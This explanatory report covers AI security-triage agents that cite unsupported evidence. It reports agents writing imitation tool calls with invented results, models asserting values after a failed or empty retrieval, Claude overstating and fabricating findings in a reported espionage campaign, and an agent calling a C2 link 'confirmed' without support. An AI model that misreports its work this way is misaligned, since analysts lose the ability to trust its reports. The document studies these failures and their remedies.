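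A tool can return misleading output even when the query is correct. Besides redacted values, Sethi and colleagues tested other results that reported success without supplying a usable value. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly in 14.0% of cases when the required field was absent, 18.6% when the value was out of date or unavailable, and 23.3% when it was garbled. Most dishonest replies in the study asserted a value, and only one of the 5,111 responses gave a value and cautioned that it might be unreliable.

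### Tool calls that failed or never ran

In the runs that Gurram studied, the tools existed but some calls never executed. *AgentAM* (2026) shows what can happen when the tools are missing. The paper's agent advises engineers on settings for printing metal parts with a laser, using figures from a separate prediction model.

In 725 runs with no tool connected, the agent never disclosed that the tool was missing. In 80.4% of the runs it wrote out a tool call as plain text, and in 17.5% it also invented a result. One invented result was a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval and a measure of fit. With a neutral prompt, the agent stopped writing imitation tool calls, but 90% of its answers to 505 requests for model outputs still contained predictions, verdicts or recommended settings. Only 5% presented these as the output of a model or database. The original prompt therefore seems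 to have affected how the agent described its source, but the agent supplied answers even without that prompt.

Similar behaviour has appeared in real intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude models against roughly 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic gives no count of these errors, but the attackers had to check Claude's results, which slowed them down. An attacker's agent has a different job from a triage agent, but both write reports for people who cannot watch every step.

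The prompt can make such reports more or less likely. Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none of their standard prompts included instructions for handling a tool failure. CrewAI's prompt had the most forceful instruction to give a final answer, and it produced the highest rate of dishonest replies, 24.67%.

The researchers then added a short instruction to their own prompt, requiring the model to write a line declaring the retrieval either OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87% on the same 688 questions. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to between 4.51% and 6.54%. The difference suggests that many of the false answers occurred because the original prompt gave the model no acceptable way to report a failed retrieval.

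### Verdicts chosen before the evidence

Some triage systems ask for the verdict first and the reasons second. Once the model has written "malicious", that word is part of its context and makes reasons that fit it more likely. Asking for the reasons first does not fully solve the problem, because the alert's title may already suggest a verdict. For security logs, the closest evidence comes from systems that had to explain an attack whether or not the logs contained enough evidence to do so.

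Li and colleagues collected 25 cases in which the available logs were insufficient to trace the attack's entry point but the company's original tool had reported success. They ran the tool three more times, and it reported success in 22, 18 and 17 of the cases. Because they chose cases in which the tool had already falsely reported success, these counts overstate how often it does so in general. In a wider check in January 2026, human reviewers confirmed the tool's result in 64.7% of cases, well below its own reported success rate. SherAgent, which is allowed to declare an investigation unsuccessful and has written criteria for success, falsely reported success in 3, 2 and 2 of the 25 cases.

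Attack narratives can also misinterpret real log events. A system called OCR-APT takes events that an anomaly detector has flagged and has a model write them up under the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance or data theft. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined its published reports on recorded attack exercises. The reports described vmstat, a routine command that displays memory and processor use, as internal reconnaissance, and lsof, which lists open files, as a sign of possible data theft. One report described a script for backing up software packages as fileless execution, privilege escalation and persistence. The commands were real, so anyone checking the cited records would find them there.

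The reports also misplaced genuine indicators, assigning only 3 of 16 known indicators to the correct attack stage in one set of recordings and 3 of 7 in another. Zheng and colleagues blame missing context. The model had no description of normal activity on those machines, and it judged each group of events without the findings from earlier groups. The report format probably made the errors worse, because every heading named an attack stage and there was no section for harmless commands.

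### Stronger models and system design

Better models make some of these errors less often. The leading ones now copy random strings well, and an agent that can run code could decrypt the hidden addresses that models in the 2024-era benchmark failed to decrypt. Sethi and colleagues found higher rates of dishonest replies in smaller models and suggest that the base rate depends on capability. In the detection-rule study, inventions increased most in models that handled long prompts poorly.

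Changing the model makes much less difference when the surrounding system doesn't give it the evidence or requires it to answer. Li and colleagues ran the original tool and SherAgent with four different models on 175 solvable cases, 125 of which had gaps in the logs. The table shows the share of cases in which each system found the attack's entry point.

| Model | Original tool | SherAgent |
|---|---|---|
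| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.4% | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.2% | 85.7% |

With the same model, the redesign added 25 to 36 percentage points, while switching models changed either system's results by at most about 7 points. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, which might do better with the original tool. The results also measure whether the system found the correct entry point, not whether each citation was accurate.

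Zheng and colleagues found much the same with attack narratives. With GPT-4o-mini, OCR-APT recovered 11 of 16 indicators and placed 3 in the correct stage. With the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, it recovered only 7 but placed 4 correctly. Their own system, which gives the model profiles of normal activity and a record of earlier findings, recovered 14 and placed 6 correctly with either model. The added context helped, but the system still placed 8 of the 14 in the wrong stage.

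Some gaps remain after a redesign. Li and colleagues traced 61.8% of SherAgent's wrong results to logs that had passed their retention limit, 33.8% to irrelevant records in the query results, and 3.6% to unsupported judgments by the model. Where the logs had expired, the record needed to answer the question no longer existed, so even a better model could only have reported the gap.

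## Empty searches and the claim that nothing was found

Four of the five claims about FIN-LT-07 cite a record or a lookup result that an analyst can try to open. For claim (e), that no other host contacted 203.0.113.40, the model can cite only its search, because the absence of contact leaves no record. Such claims matter a great deal in triage because "no related activity was found" is a natural reason to close an alert.

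### What an empty result supports

An empty log search supports only the claim that nothing matched the query's condition in the source and period searched, among the records that had arrived when the query ran. Concluding that the activity did not happen also requires that the activity would have left a record, that the SIEM would have collected that record, and that the query would have matched it.

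How strongly an empty result suggests that an activity did not happen depends on how likely the search was to find it. Let *p* be the probability that the search would have found the activity if it had happened. If it did not happen, the search comes back empty anyway, so by Bayes' rule an empty result multiplies the odds that it happened by 1 − *p*. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4. A thorough search with *p* = 0.95 lowers them to 1 to 80, while a poor one with *p* = 0.1 lowers them only to about 1 to 4.4. Both results would appear in a justification as "nothing was found", so a reader needs the query itself, its source, the period it covered and the time it ran to tell them apart. A checker can also use these details to run the search again.

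### Other causes of an empty result

A wrong field name can easily make a search come back empty. According to Elastic's *Troubleshoot searches*, a guide to the search engine Elasticsearch, a query on a field that does not exist returns no results. A query on an index (a named collection of records) that does not exist returns an error, so a misspelled field name is harder to notice than a misspelled index name.

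The company's newer query language, ES|QL, is stricter. By default it rejects a field that none of the searched indexes defines, as Elastic's *Query unmapped fields without reindexing* explains. But if one index defines the field and another doesn't, records from the second get an empty value and the query runs normally. A search of laptop and server logs on a field that only the laptop logs define would miss every server. Old records keep the empty value even if the missing definition is added later, although their original text still contains the real value.

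A search can also come back empty because it uses the right field but the wrong value. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services, not security tools. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" and none for "vice_president", and reported success both times. A SIEM search for "daryl" could fail in the same way if the logs store the name as "CORP\daryl".

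A search can also miss records that arrive late. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes and searches the previous five minutes, and an event that reaches the SIEM two minutes after it happens. The first run takes place before the event arrives. By the next run, the event is more than five minutes old, so the time filter excludes it even though the SIEM now holds it. The five-minute wait built into Google's triage agent helps only with sources that deliver their records within that time.

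Some records never become searchable. Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, can archive every event it receives, but the archive is off by default because it takes so much storage. Without it, an analyst can search only the events that triggered a rule. A connection that triggered no rule would be missing from the results, however well the analyst wrote the query.

An analyst or the surrounding software can test for each of these causes, mostly with short queries of the kind Elastic's guide recommends.

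| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The source has no such field | List the fields the source defines |
| The logs write the value differently | List the field's most common values |
| The window is too short or in the wrong time zone | Compare it with the times in the alert, then widen it |
| The records have not arrived | Find the newest record in the source and its usual delay |
| The SIEM never collected the records or has deleted them | Count all records from that machine in the period |

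### Empty results and failed queries

A failed query has searched nothing, and models usually report the failure when the tool returns an error. Under the main prompt that Sethi and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest replies after a reported server error or timeout, but 8.1% of its replies were dishonest when the tool reported success and returned no data. That rate is low compared with the rate for redacted values, but the test questions were about one specific value, such as an account balance, which an empty reply plainly doesn't contain. An agent checking whether anything else happened can easily take an empty reply to mean that nothing did.

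*SilentProbe* comes closer to that situation. It tested models on questions such as how many people work in engineering at US companies, using a service that did not recognise "engineering" as a department. In 94 runs the model ended up with zero rows and a success status. In 41% of these runs the final answer told the user that there were no such people (28% without any caveat), and in 12% it gave an invented figure. Most answers hedged, but only 11 of the 94 runs tried another search value, and none of those found one that worked. In one, the model removed the filter and received 42.6 million rows.

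A better interface prevented most of this. The service described its department field with a single example, and in all 88 attempts models chose a value it did not accept. Li, Guo and colleagues added the accepted values to the machine-readable description of the tool, which shows the model its options and lets software reject anything else. Silent failures fell to 0 in 89. A SIEM tool could list its accepted field names and event types in the same way.

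*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) moves the decision from the model to the software that runs the agent's tool calls. This software tests every result, repeats the check once if the result fails, and then decides what to do. The outcome depends far less on which model is in use. However, the method's parameter check cannot detect a filter written inside a query string, which is where SIEM queries usually put their filters.

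### Claim (e) on FIN-LT-07

Suppose the search behind claim (e) looked for connections to 203.0.113.40 from any machine except FIN-LT-07 between 09:10 and 09:20, and returned nothing. That result would support the claim "The SIEM's network logs show no other host contacting 203.0.113.40 between 09:10 and 09:20." The justification overstated the finding by leaving out the source and the period. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of error "silent amplification". The agent treats partial output as complete, which turns a fairly harmless limit of the tool into a more serious mistake.

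The analyst should repeat the search over the whole day and the days before it, since another employee may have pasted the same command at 08:30. Event 4490 does not exist, so nobody has yet shown that the SIEM records connections to this address at all. For that reason, the new search should also include FIN-LT-07.

If the search finds the laptop's own connection, for example in a web proxy log, then that log captures such traffic, and the absence of other hosts that use the same proxy is meaningful evidence that they did not connect. If the laptop is missing too, either it never connected or its connection wasn't logged, and the search cannot distinguish between the two. Sysmon does not log network connections by default, so an unlogged connection is a serious possibility. In that case, the case file should record that the spread of the attack is unknown.

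### Empty searches in ALERT-BENCH

The best evidence on how triage agents respond to empty searches comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built by replaying recorded logs through a working Wazuh SIEM. The agent began each investigation with only one alert. It could retrieve related alerts, search for a user name or address, count alerts over time, look for unusual patterns and identify machines. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert and justify its decision. It could not see the correct labels through the tools.

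Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. Almost all of these came from its opening stages: a search for hidden directories on a web server produced 126, and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software, produced 94. Five approaches were each run on every alert using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is now well behind the best. The table's counts for ReAct and Self-Refine were calculated from the paper's other totals.

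| Approach | How it works | Attacks missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each tool call after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) |
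| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

Even the best approach missed 40.4% of the attacks. The more elaborate approaches did worse and used more tokens, with CoVe using more than six times as many per alert as Direct-Prompt. Only 26 of the 225 attacks were missed by all five approaches, so the available evidence was enough for at least one approach to catch the rest.

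Tsegai and colleagues then compared investigations in which at least one search returned a record with those in which none did. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved nothing and 30.3% when it retrieved something. The rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its queries came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

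Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after investigations that retrieved nothing. Of these dismissals, 937 (81.6%) were correct and 211 were missed attacks. Harmless alerts made up 82.0% of the whole sample, so closing alerts at random would have been right about as often. In this test, an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless, though the agents treated it as evidence.

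These results are associations. Some attacks may leave few related records and also be hard to recognise, which would produce the same pattern even if empty results did not influence the model. An agent that misunderstands an alert may both search for the wrong thing and reach the wrong verdict. Tsegai and colleagues offer the harmless alerts as a control, because there retrieving records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. This control is weak because the agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, so the rate had little room to rise. A direct test would give the model the same alert twice, once with records and once with an empty result, and compare the verdicts.

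Empty searches also can't account for most of the errors. The five approaches missed attacks 602 times in total, and in 391 of those cases the agent had retrieved at least one record. Direct-Prompt dismissed more than a quarter of the attacks for which its searches returned records.

### Reviewing a decision in the same context

As a safeguard, Self-Refine and CoVe have the model review its decision before it closes the alert, with the whole investigation still in its context, and both made the results worse.

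| | Self-Refine | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 95 | 157 |
| Errors repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions turned into errors | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

F1 combines precision, the share of escalated alerts that were attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the system escalated. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so a system scores well only if both are high.

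Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 changes it had retrieved no new record, so it was reinterpreting the records it already had. CoVe mostly shifted decisions the other way, towards dismissal, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Its checking questions may have led to more searches that found nothing, which would fit the pattern above, but the paper does not test this.

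Self-review does work on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Having the models review their answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On two tests of harder reasoning and expert knowledge, it made correct answers wrong in up to 13.25% of cases. The benefit tended to be larger where a model could check an answer against explicit criteria. By that measure, self-review is promising for checking whether event 4471 lists Word as the parent, but not for deciding whether an alert is an attack.

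Reviewing in a fresh context is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A review in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Repeating a review in the same context therefore seems unhelpful, but a new context alone may not add much.

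### How AIDA handles missing evidence

Tsegai and colleagues designed a replacement called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It divides the work among four roles, three played by a language model and one by conventional software. All four share a running record of the case, called a ledger. They can add entries to it but cannot change existing ones.

1. The investigator, which the paper calls the Strategist, decides what to look for. After at most five tool calls it must commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries behind it.
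2. The Executor runs each search without using a language model. It writes the result to the ledger as records found, an empty search or a failed call, and notes which operation produced it.
3. The challenger, or Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts appear in the ledger, then looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the verdict.
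4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It can decide the case or name the missing evidence and order another round, up to a limit of three.

The separate entry types keep a timeout from being mistaken for "nothing found" as the case moves between roles. The investigator treats an empty search as an open gap unless it helps establish a harmless explanation.

The Judge also applies different standards to escalation and dismissal because a dismissed alert may get no further attention. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while dismissal requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

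If *q* is the probability that an alert is an attack, dismissing it makes sense only when *q* times the loss from a missed attack is less than (1 − *q*) times the loss from a needless escalation. Among the 1,148 dismissals that followed empty investigations, 18.4% were attacks. Dismissing those alerts made sense only if a missed attack was less than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless escalation, and few organisations would rate an intrusion that low. The break-even ratio would be higher in a SOC where attacks are rarer, but more alerts would also go unchecked there.

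Commercial products have also begun to treat the two outcomes differently. Elastic's alert-triage workflow closes alerts automatically only if a customer enables this feature, and then only when the model classifies an alert as a false positive with confidence above a chosen threshold. However, a model can be confident based on little evidence, so the threshold does not ensure that the agent searched widely enough.

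In one of AIDA's own cases, seven successful mail logins for the user rebecca.blake came from one internal address within three minutes. The investigator called them an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because the timing looked automated. The challenger replied that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. It relied partly on the absence of records, but it also noted that the retrieved history covered the account for the surrounding period, which gives that absence some weight as evidence.

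### Where the improvement came from

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Nearly all of the additional escalations were attacks the others missed, since attacks make up 18.0% of the sample. AIDA retrieved at least one record for every attack alert before reaching a final decision. It made about twice as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation, while the earlier approaches made roughly the same number before either.

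The researchers' ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures the effect, suggests that the credit does not belong to the challenger and the Judge. It used 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks, and kept the Executor and the ledger in every version of the system.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
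| Investigator and challenger | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and Judge | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone scored 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system. The difference is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.004 to 0.093). Both versions missed 4 of the 54 attacks, so their recall was identical. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with five for the investigator alone, and used more than five times as many tokens.

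The main experiment supports the same conclusion. The Judge overruled the investigator 31 times in 1,247 cases and was right each time, but always by changing an escalation to a dismissal. The review stages spared analysts some harmless alerts but caught no attacks the investigator had missed. The option to order more evidence made no difference with GPT-4.1, because every case ended in the first round.

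The Judge has the clearest measured benefit. Removing it and letting the challenger decide lowered F1 to 0.895, significantly below the full system. But that version also scored below the investigator alone, so part of the Judge's benefit may come from reducing the challenger's influence. The result gives only limited support to the idea that independent review fixed the problem of missed attacks.

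The fall in missed attacks must therefore come mainly from the investigator and the parts around it. The typed entries and the ledger may have helped, but the ablation never removed them. The investigator's instructions are another likely cause. They describe dismissal as the riskier decision, tell the model to try other searches after an empty result, and warn that "absence of corroborating events in tool searches is not evidence the alert is benign". They add that for scanning, the alert may be the only signal. In this scenario, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from directory searches and WordPress scans, so this advice applied to almost every attack alert. The researchers had also tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would take little effort and would show how much of the gain comes from wording alone.

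The gain carries over to a second recorded scenario, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, where AIDA reached a recall of 0.950 with the same instructions. It missed only one attack there, after a search that was too narrow. The alert concerned one request in a long series of guesses at directory names on a web server. The investigator searched for the exact path in that request, which appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The challenger and the Judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert.

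## Threat-intelligence hits and file hashes

Claim (d) in the FIN-LT-07 case, that 41 antivirus engines flag a file's hash, depends on evidence that the organisation does not hold. The fields in event 4471 stay the same, but a threat-intelligence service can return a different result for the hash next week, and each result is a set of fallible verdicts. A model can therefore copy a result exactly and still be wrong about what it establishes.

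### What a reputation lookup returns

According to VirusTotal's help page *I am experiencing a false positive*, the service collects antivirus vendors' results but produces no scanning verdicts of its own, and it cannot remove a vendor's detection. A justification that reads "VirusTotal confirmed the file as malware" therefore credits VirusTotal with a verdict it did not make.

For a file, the response lists each engine's result, version and last signature update, and totals the results by category. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* defines "undetected" to mean that the engine gave no verdict, which is different from "harmless". Other categories cover engines that failed, timed out or cannot read that type of file. If 4 of 70 engines flag a file, the other 66 did not necessarily clear it.

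Domain lookups are easier to misread. Google Threat Intelligence's *Domains* describes a "reputation" score that comes from registered users' votes, not from the engines. In the page's sample response, three engines call a domain harmless and none calls it malicious, yet two other services categorise it as a "known infection source" and as part of "bot networks". A model could accurately quote the engine results to support a benign verdict or the categories to support a malicious one. The sample's engine results date from December 2022 and its DNS records from June 2020, so a model that gave one date for the whole response would misdate part of it by years.

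Providers often disagree. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database*, a public list of addresses that spread malware, shows that four of nine blocklists listed or blocked the host help.steampowered-check.com, three did not, and the status of two was unknown. Providers can disagree without any of them being wrong, because scanners look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), three scanners examined add-ons for AI agents, and 81.9% of the 35,600 flagged add-ons were flagged by only one of the three.

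The share of engines that flag something is also not the probability that it is malicious. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports*, analysed reports on 1.58 billion web addresses and found that almost half of the scanners never detect certain types of attack. Some scanners also tend to flag the same addresses, so two detections may not be independent.

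A low detection count makes it hard to tell whether a domain is malicious or benign. *MANTIS* (2025) presents a system that predicts which domains are malicious. Of 621 domains it submitted to VirusTotal, only 28.9% initially had detections from at least five engines. But in *DomainHarvester* (2024), some engines flagged 558 of the 10,000 domains on a list of the most popular.

Lookup results change as vendors add and withdraw detections. In *Maat* (2020), only 15% of a collection of Android apps had identical verdicts on 12 and 26 April 2019. Choo and colleagues observed that VirusTotal reuses a recent report on a web address unless the user asks for a new scan, so a repeated lookup may also return an old result. Repeating a lookup therefore cannot show which result the model originally received.

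### A domain flagged by 17 of 95 engines

A published ticket shows how a model can turn an accurate lookup into an overstated claim. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a University of South Florida project in which researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. They built a triage agent on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model they could run inside the SOC's network.

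The researchers worked through eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which method came first. They report that the agent cut the time by about 40%, but the times they list show a total cut of 36%, from 105 minutes to 68. The cut was 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand and only 4% on the four they first did with the agent, because the second attempt benefited from the first. Comparing only first attempts, which involved different tickets, gives a cut of 37%.

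Eight tickets are too few for a precise estimate. The people who timed the work had also built the tool, a source of bias the researchers acknowledge. The researchers illustrated the reports' quality with two cases and did not count errors in the evidence.

In one case, an alert flagged a connection from a machine on the network to the address 100.25.116.109 over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The alert's signature linked the connection to a backdoor called SteamCleanup and to rt-guard.com, its command-and-control (C2) domain. Attackers use C2 servers to send commands to machines they have taken over. The agent searched two log systems, looked up the domain and the address on VirusTotal, and traced the traffic to a Windows device and its owner. The table compares the agent's report with the evidence in the paper.

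| Wording in the agent's report | Evidence in the lookup and logs | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The device contacted the address "over TLS" | The alert specifies TLS on port 443, and a log line shows a connection to that port at 19:25:54 | Supported |
| The domain has "17/95 VT detections" | 17 of 95 engines flag the domain and none flags the address | Supported, though the summary leaves out the zero |
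| The domain is a "confirmed SteamCleanup C2 host" | The lookup gives detection counts and a negative reputation score, but no malware name or C2 role | "Confirmed" goes too far |
| "Repeated outbound TLS sessions" | One log line shows port 443 and the other port 80, normally used for unencrypted web traffic | "Repeated" goes too far |
| The sessions indicate "malicious beaconing behavior" | The two connections are less than three minutes apart | "Beaconing" goes too far |
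| The host is "likely compromised" | The alert, the lookup and the connections together | A reasonable inference, suitably hedged |

Beaconing is the regular contact an infected machine makes with its C2 server to ask for commands. Two connections cannot establish a regular pattern. The paper abbreviates the log results, so the agent may have seen more connections. Readers cannot verify the pattern from the published evidence.

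The word "confirmed" is a different kind of problem because the claim is well supported, but not by the agent's lookup. *Distribution of Backdoor Malware with Legitimate Signature, Disguised as Steam Cleanup Tool*, an analysis by the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists rt-guard.com among the malware's C2 domains. The agent took the name SteamCleanup and the C2 role from the alert, so it presented the claim it was supposed to investigate as a finding. It could have fixed this by citing AhnLab's analysis.

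AhnLab's analysis also suggests how to test the rest of the report. The malware creates scheduled tasks that run at startup and every hour after that, so a search covering most of a day could reveal regular contact. Finding one of these tasks, WiFiSpeedScheduler, on the device would be much stronger evidence of infection than any number of detections for the domain. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, caution that a connection to a known C2 server is not necessarily a problem, particularly if the server is a hijacked machine that still does legitimate work.

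Banstola and colleagues present this ticket as a success. The agent chose sensible searches, found the device, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. Its instructions also required it to attach the raw logs and tool outputs, which would let an analyst find the details missing from the summary. A more accurate summary would have been: "17 of 95 engines flag rt-guard.com, which AhnLab lists as a C2 domain. The device connected to an associated address on ports 80 and 443, and we have not yet checked for regular contact or for the malware itself."

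On another ticket, the agent reached the wrong verdict by relying on reputation. The alert reported a possible SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a web request, that used the REVERSE function. The agent treated the signature match and VirusTotal's detections for the sender's address as strong evidence, called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the host. But the detections described only the sender's reputation and could not show what this request contained. An analyst then told the agent to examine the traffic. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

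### Commit identifiers and file hashes

A model can also look up the wrong kind of value. In threat reports, a hash identifies a malicious file, but many other things have identifiers that look the same. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark based on the work of a large technology company's threat-intelligence team. The models extracted technical details from published articles about attacks, so the benchmark did not involve SIEM records or alert triage.

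One model found a commit identifier beginning "96ad4e" and reported it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. A commit is a saved version of a project in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. Git uses SHA-1 by default to name commits, so their identifiers, like the SHA-1 hashes of files, have 40 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 or a to f).

A format check that looks for 40 hexadecimal characters will accept a Git commit identifier as a file's SHA-1 hash. The identifier is a SHA-1 hash, but Git computes it from a description of the commit, not from a file. Lookup results can cause the same confusion. Google's sample domain response includes a 40-character fingerprint of the website's security certificate, which a model could copy into a justification as a file hash.

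If a model mistakes another value, such as a commit hash, for a file hash, looking it up may not expose the mistake. VirusTotal will probably have no file with that hash, but the same is true of new malware that nobody has submitted. A SIEM search for the value among file hashes will also find nothing, and a model could then report that the malicious file is not on any machine. Software can prevent this by storing each value with the name of its source field, such as "commit" or "file SHA-1", and rejecting a value of one type where the other is required. Values quoted from prose have no field name, so a checker has to read the surrounding sentence to identify them.

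Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models, all now old. Between 69% and 88% of the indicators the models extracted were correct. Putting the same models in a larger system that checked details against sources such as VirusTotal and used expert feedback raised that share by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lookups. The commit identifier was in the source, so that error is separate from the invented internet addresses described earlier.

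### Attack techniques with the wrong name

Justifications often label activity with a number from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. A model in the same benchmark wrote "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control". User Account Control is the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program makes administrative changes, but T1556.004 is "Modify Authentication Process: Network Device Authentication", which concerns tampering with how routers and similar equipment verify logins.

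Software can catch this mismatch by looking up the number in the version of the catalogue the organisation uses, but it cannot tell whether the number or the name is wrong. In this case, the experts kept the number and corrected the name, but another model might describe the right technique and attach the wrong number. Replacing the name automatically would then turn a visible error into a consistent but false label.

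A technique's number and name can match and still describe something that never happened. If a model wrongly reports that Word started PowerShell on FIN-LT-07, it may choose the technique for opening a malicious file and give the correct number and name. Only 18% to 35% of the techniques the models assigned in the benchmark matched the experts' choices. The larger system raised this to between 21% and 42%, but it found slightly fewer of the experts' techniques. Unlike matching T1556.004 to its name, assigning a technique takes judgment, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

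### Making the citation checkable

Someone who reads a justification a month later should be able to see what the threat-intelligence provider returned at the time and why that result matters for the machine in the alert.

| Part of the citation | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact indicator, in full and with its type | A shortened hash or an unlabelled 40-character string may refer to something else |
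| The provider | Services use different sources and scoring methods |
| The time of the lookup, and of the scan behind it | The result may have changed, or may already have been old |
| The raw response | It shows the categories, dates and contrary results that a summary omits |
| A local record containing the indicator | A dangerous file or domain matters to the case only if it appeared on the host |

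If a justification describes what an indicator does, the provider's response must also support that description. abuse.ch's *ThreatFox IOC Database* lists steam-cloud.pro as a C2 domain associated with IClickFix malware, with a confidence level of 75% and a link to a reference. This classification is still an opinion, but it supports calling the domain a C2 host, which a count of engines does not.

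Suppose the software on FIN-LT-07 saved the response to the lookup behind claim (d). The response shows that 4 engines flagged the file, 58 gave no verdict and 10 could not read that file type. The number 41 does not appear, so the model misquoted the result. Without the saved response, an analyst who repeated the lookup a month later and found 4 detections could not be sure the model had misquoted it. Vendors might have withdrawn 37 detections since then, although that would be an unusually large change, so the analyst should mark the original count unresolved.

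The citation also lacks a local record, since event 4471 contains only PowerShell's hash. If the flagged file ran on the laptop, its process-start record should contain its hash, which the analyst can compare with the one in the lookup. If no record contains the lookup's hash, the lookup may be about a file that was never on the laptop.

Four detections neither clear the file nor prove that it is malicious. Detection results for a new file can take weeks to stabilize, and an attacker can give known malware a new hash with a trivial change. The verdict on FIN-LT-07 may still be right, but a responder who sees 4 detections instead of 41 has more reason to examine the file and the history of Run commands before accepting the verdict.

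## Measuring how often cited evidence is unsupported

An organisation considering relying on a triage agent needs to know how often the agent's justifications contain false evidence. The measured rate depends heavily on what the organisation counts. The table applies four common-sense measures to the justification for FIN-LT-07.

| Measure | Calculation | FIN-LT-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | Supported claims, out of all claims | 1 of 5 (20%) |
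| Citation resolution | Citations that lead to a real record, lookup or search, out of all citations | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Exactness | Citations whose source the model reported correctly, out of those that resolve | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Faulty justifications | Justifications with at least one fault, out of all justifications | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Only the citation of event 4490 fails to resolve. The model reported its source correctly in claims (a) and (e), but claim (e) is overstated, so it counts as exact but not supported. This justification would look fairly good if a vendor published only the share of citations that resolve.

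These measures come from general research on language models. Yun and colleagues point to FActScore, which checks a text one small factual claim at a time, and ALCE, which scores an answer and its citations separately.

### From single claims to whole justifications

Many justifications can contain an unsupported claim even when most claims are supported. If a justification makes *n* claims and each is independently supported with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are supported is *p*ⁿ. With eight claims and *p* = 0.95, that chance is about 66%, so about a third of justifications contain at least one unsupported claim. For 95% of eight-claim justifications to be fully supported, 99.4% of claims would have to be supported.

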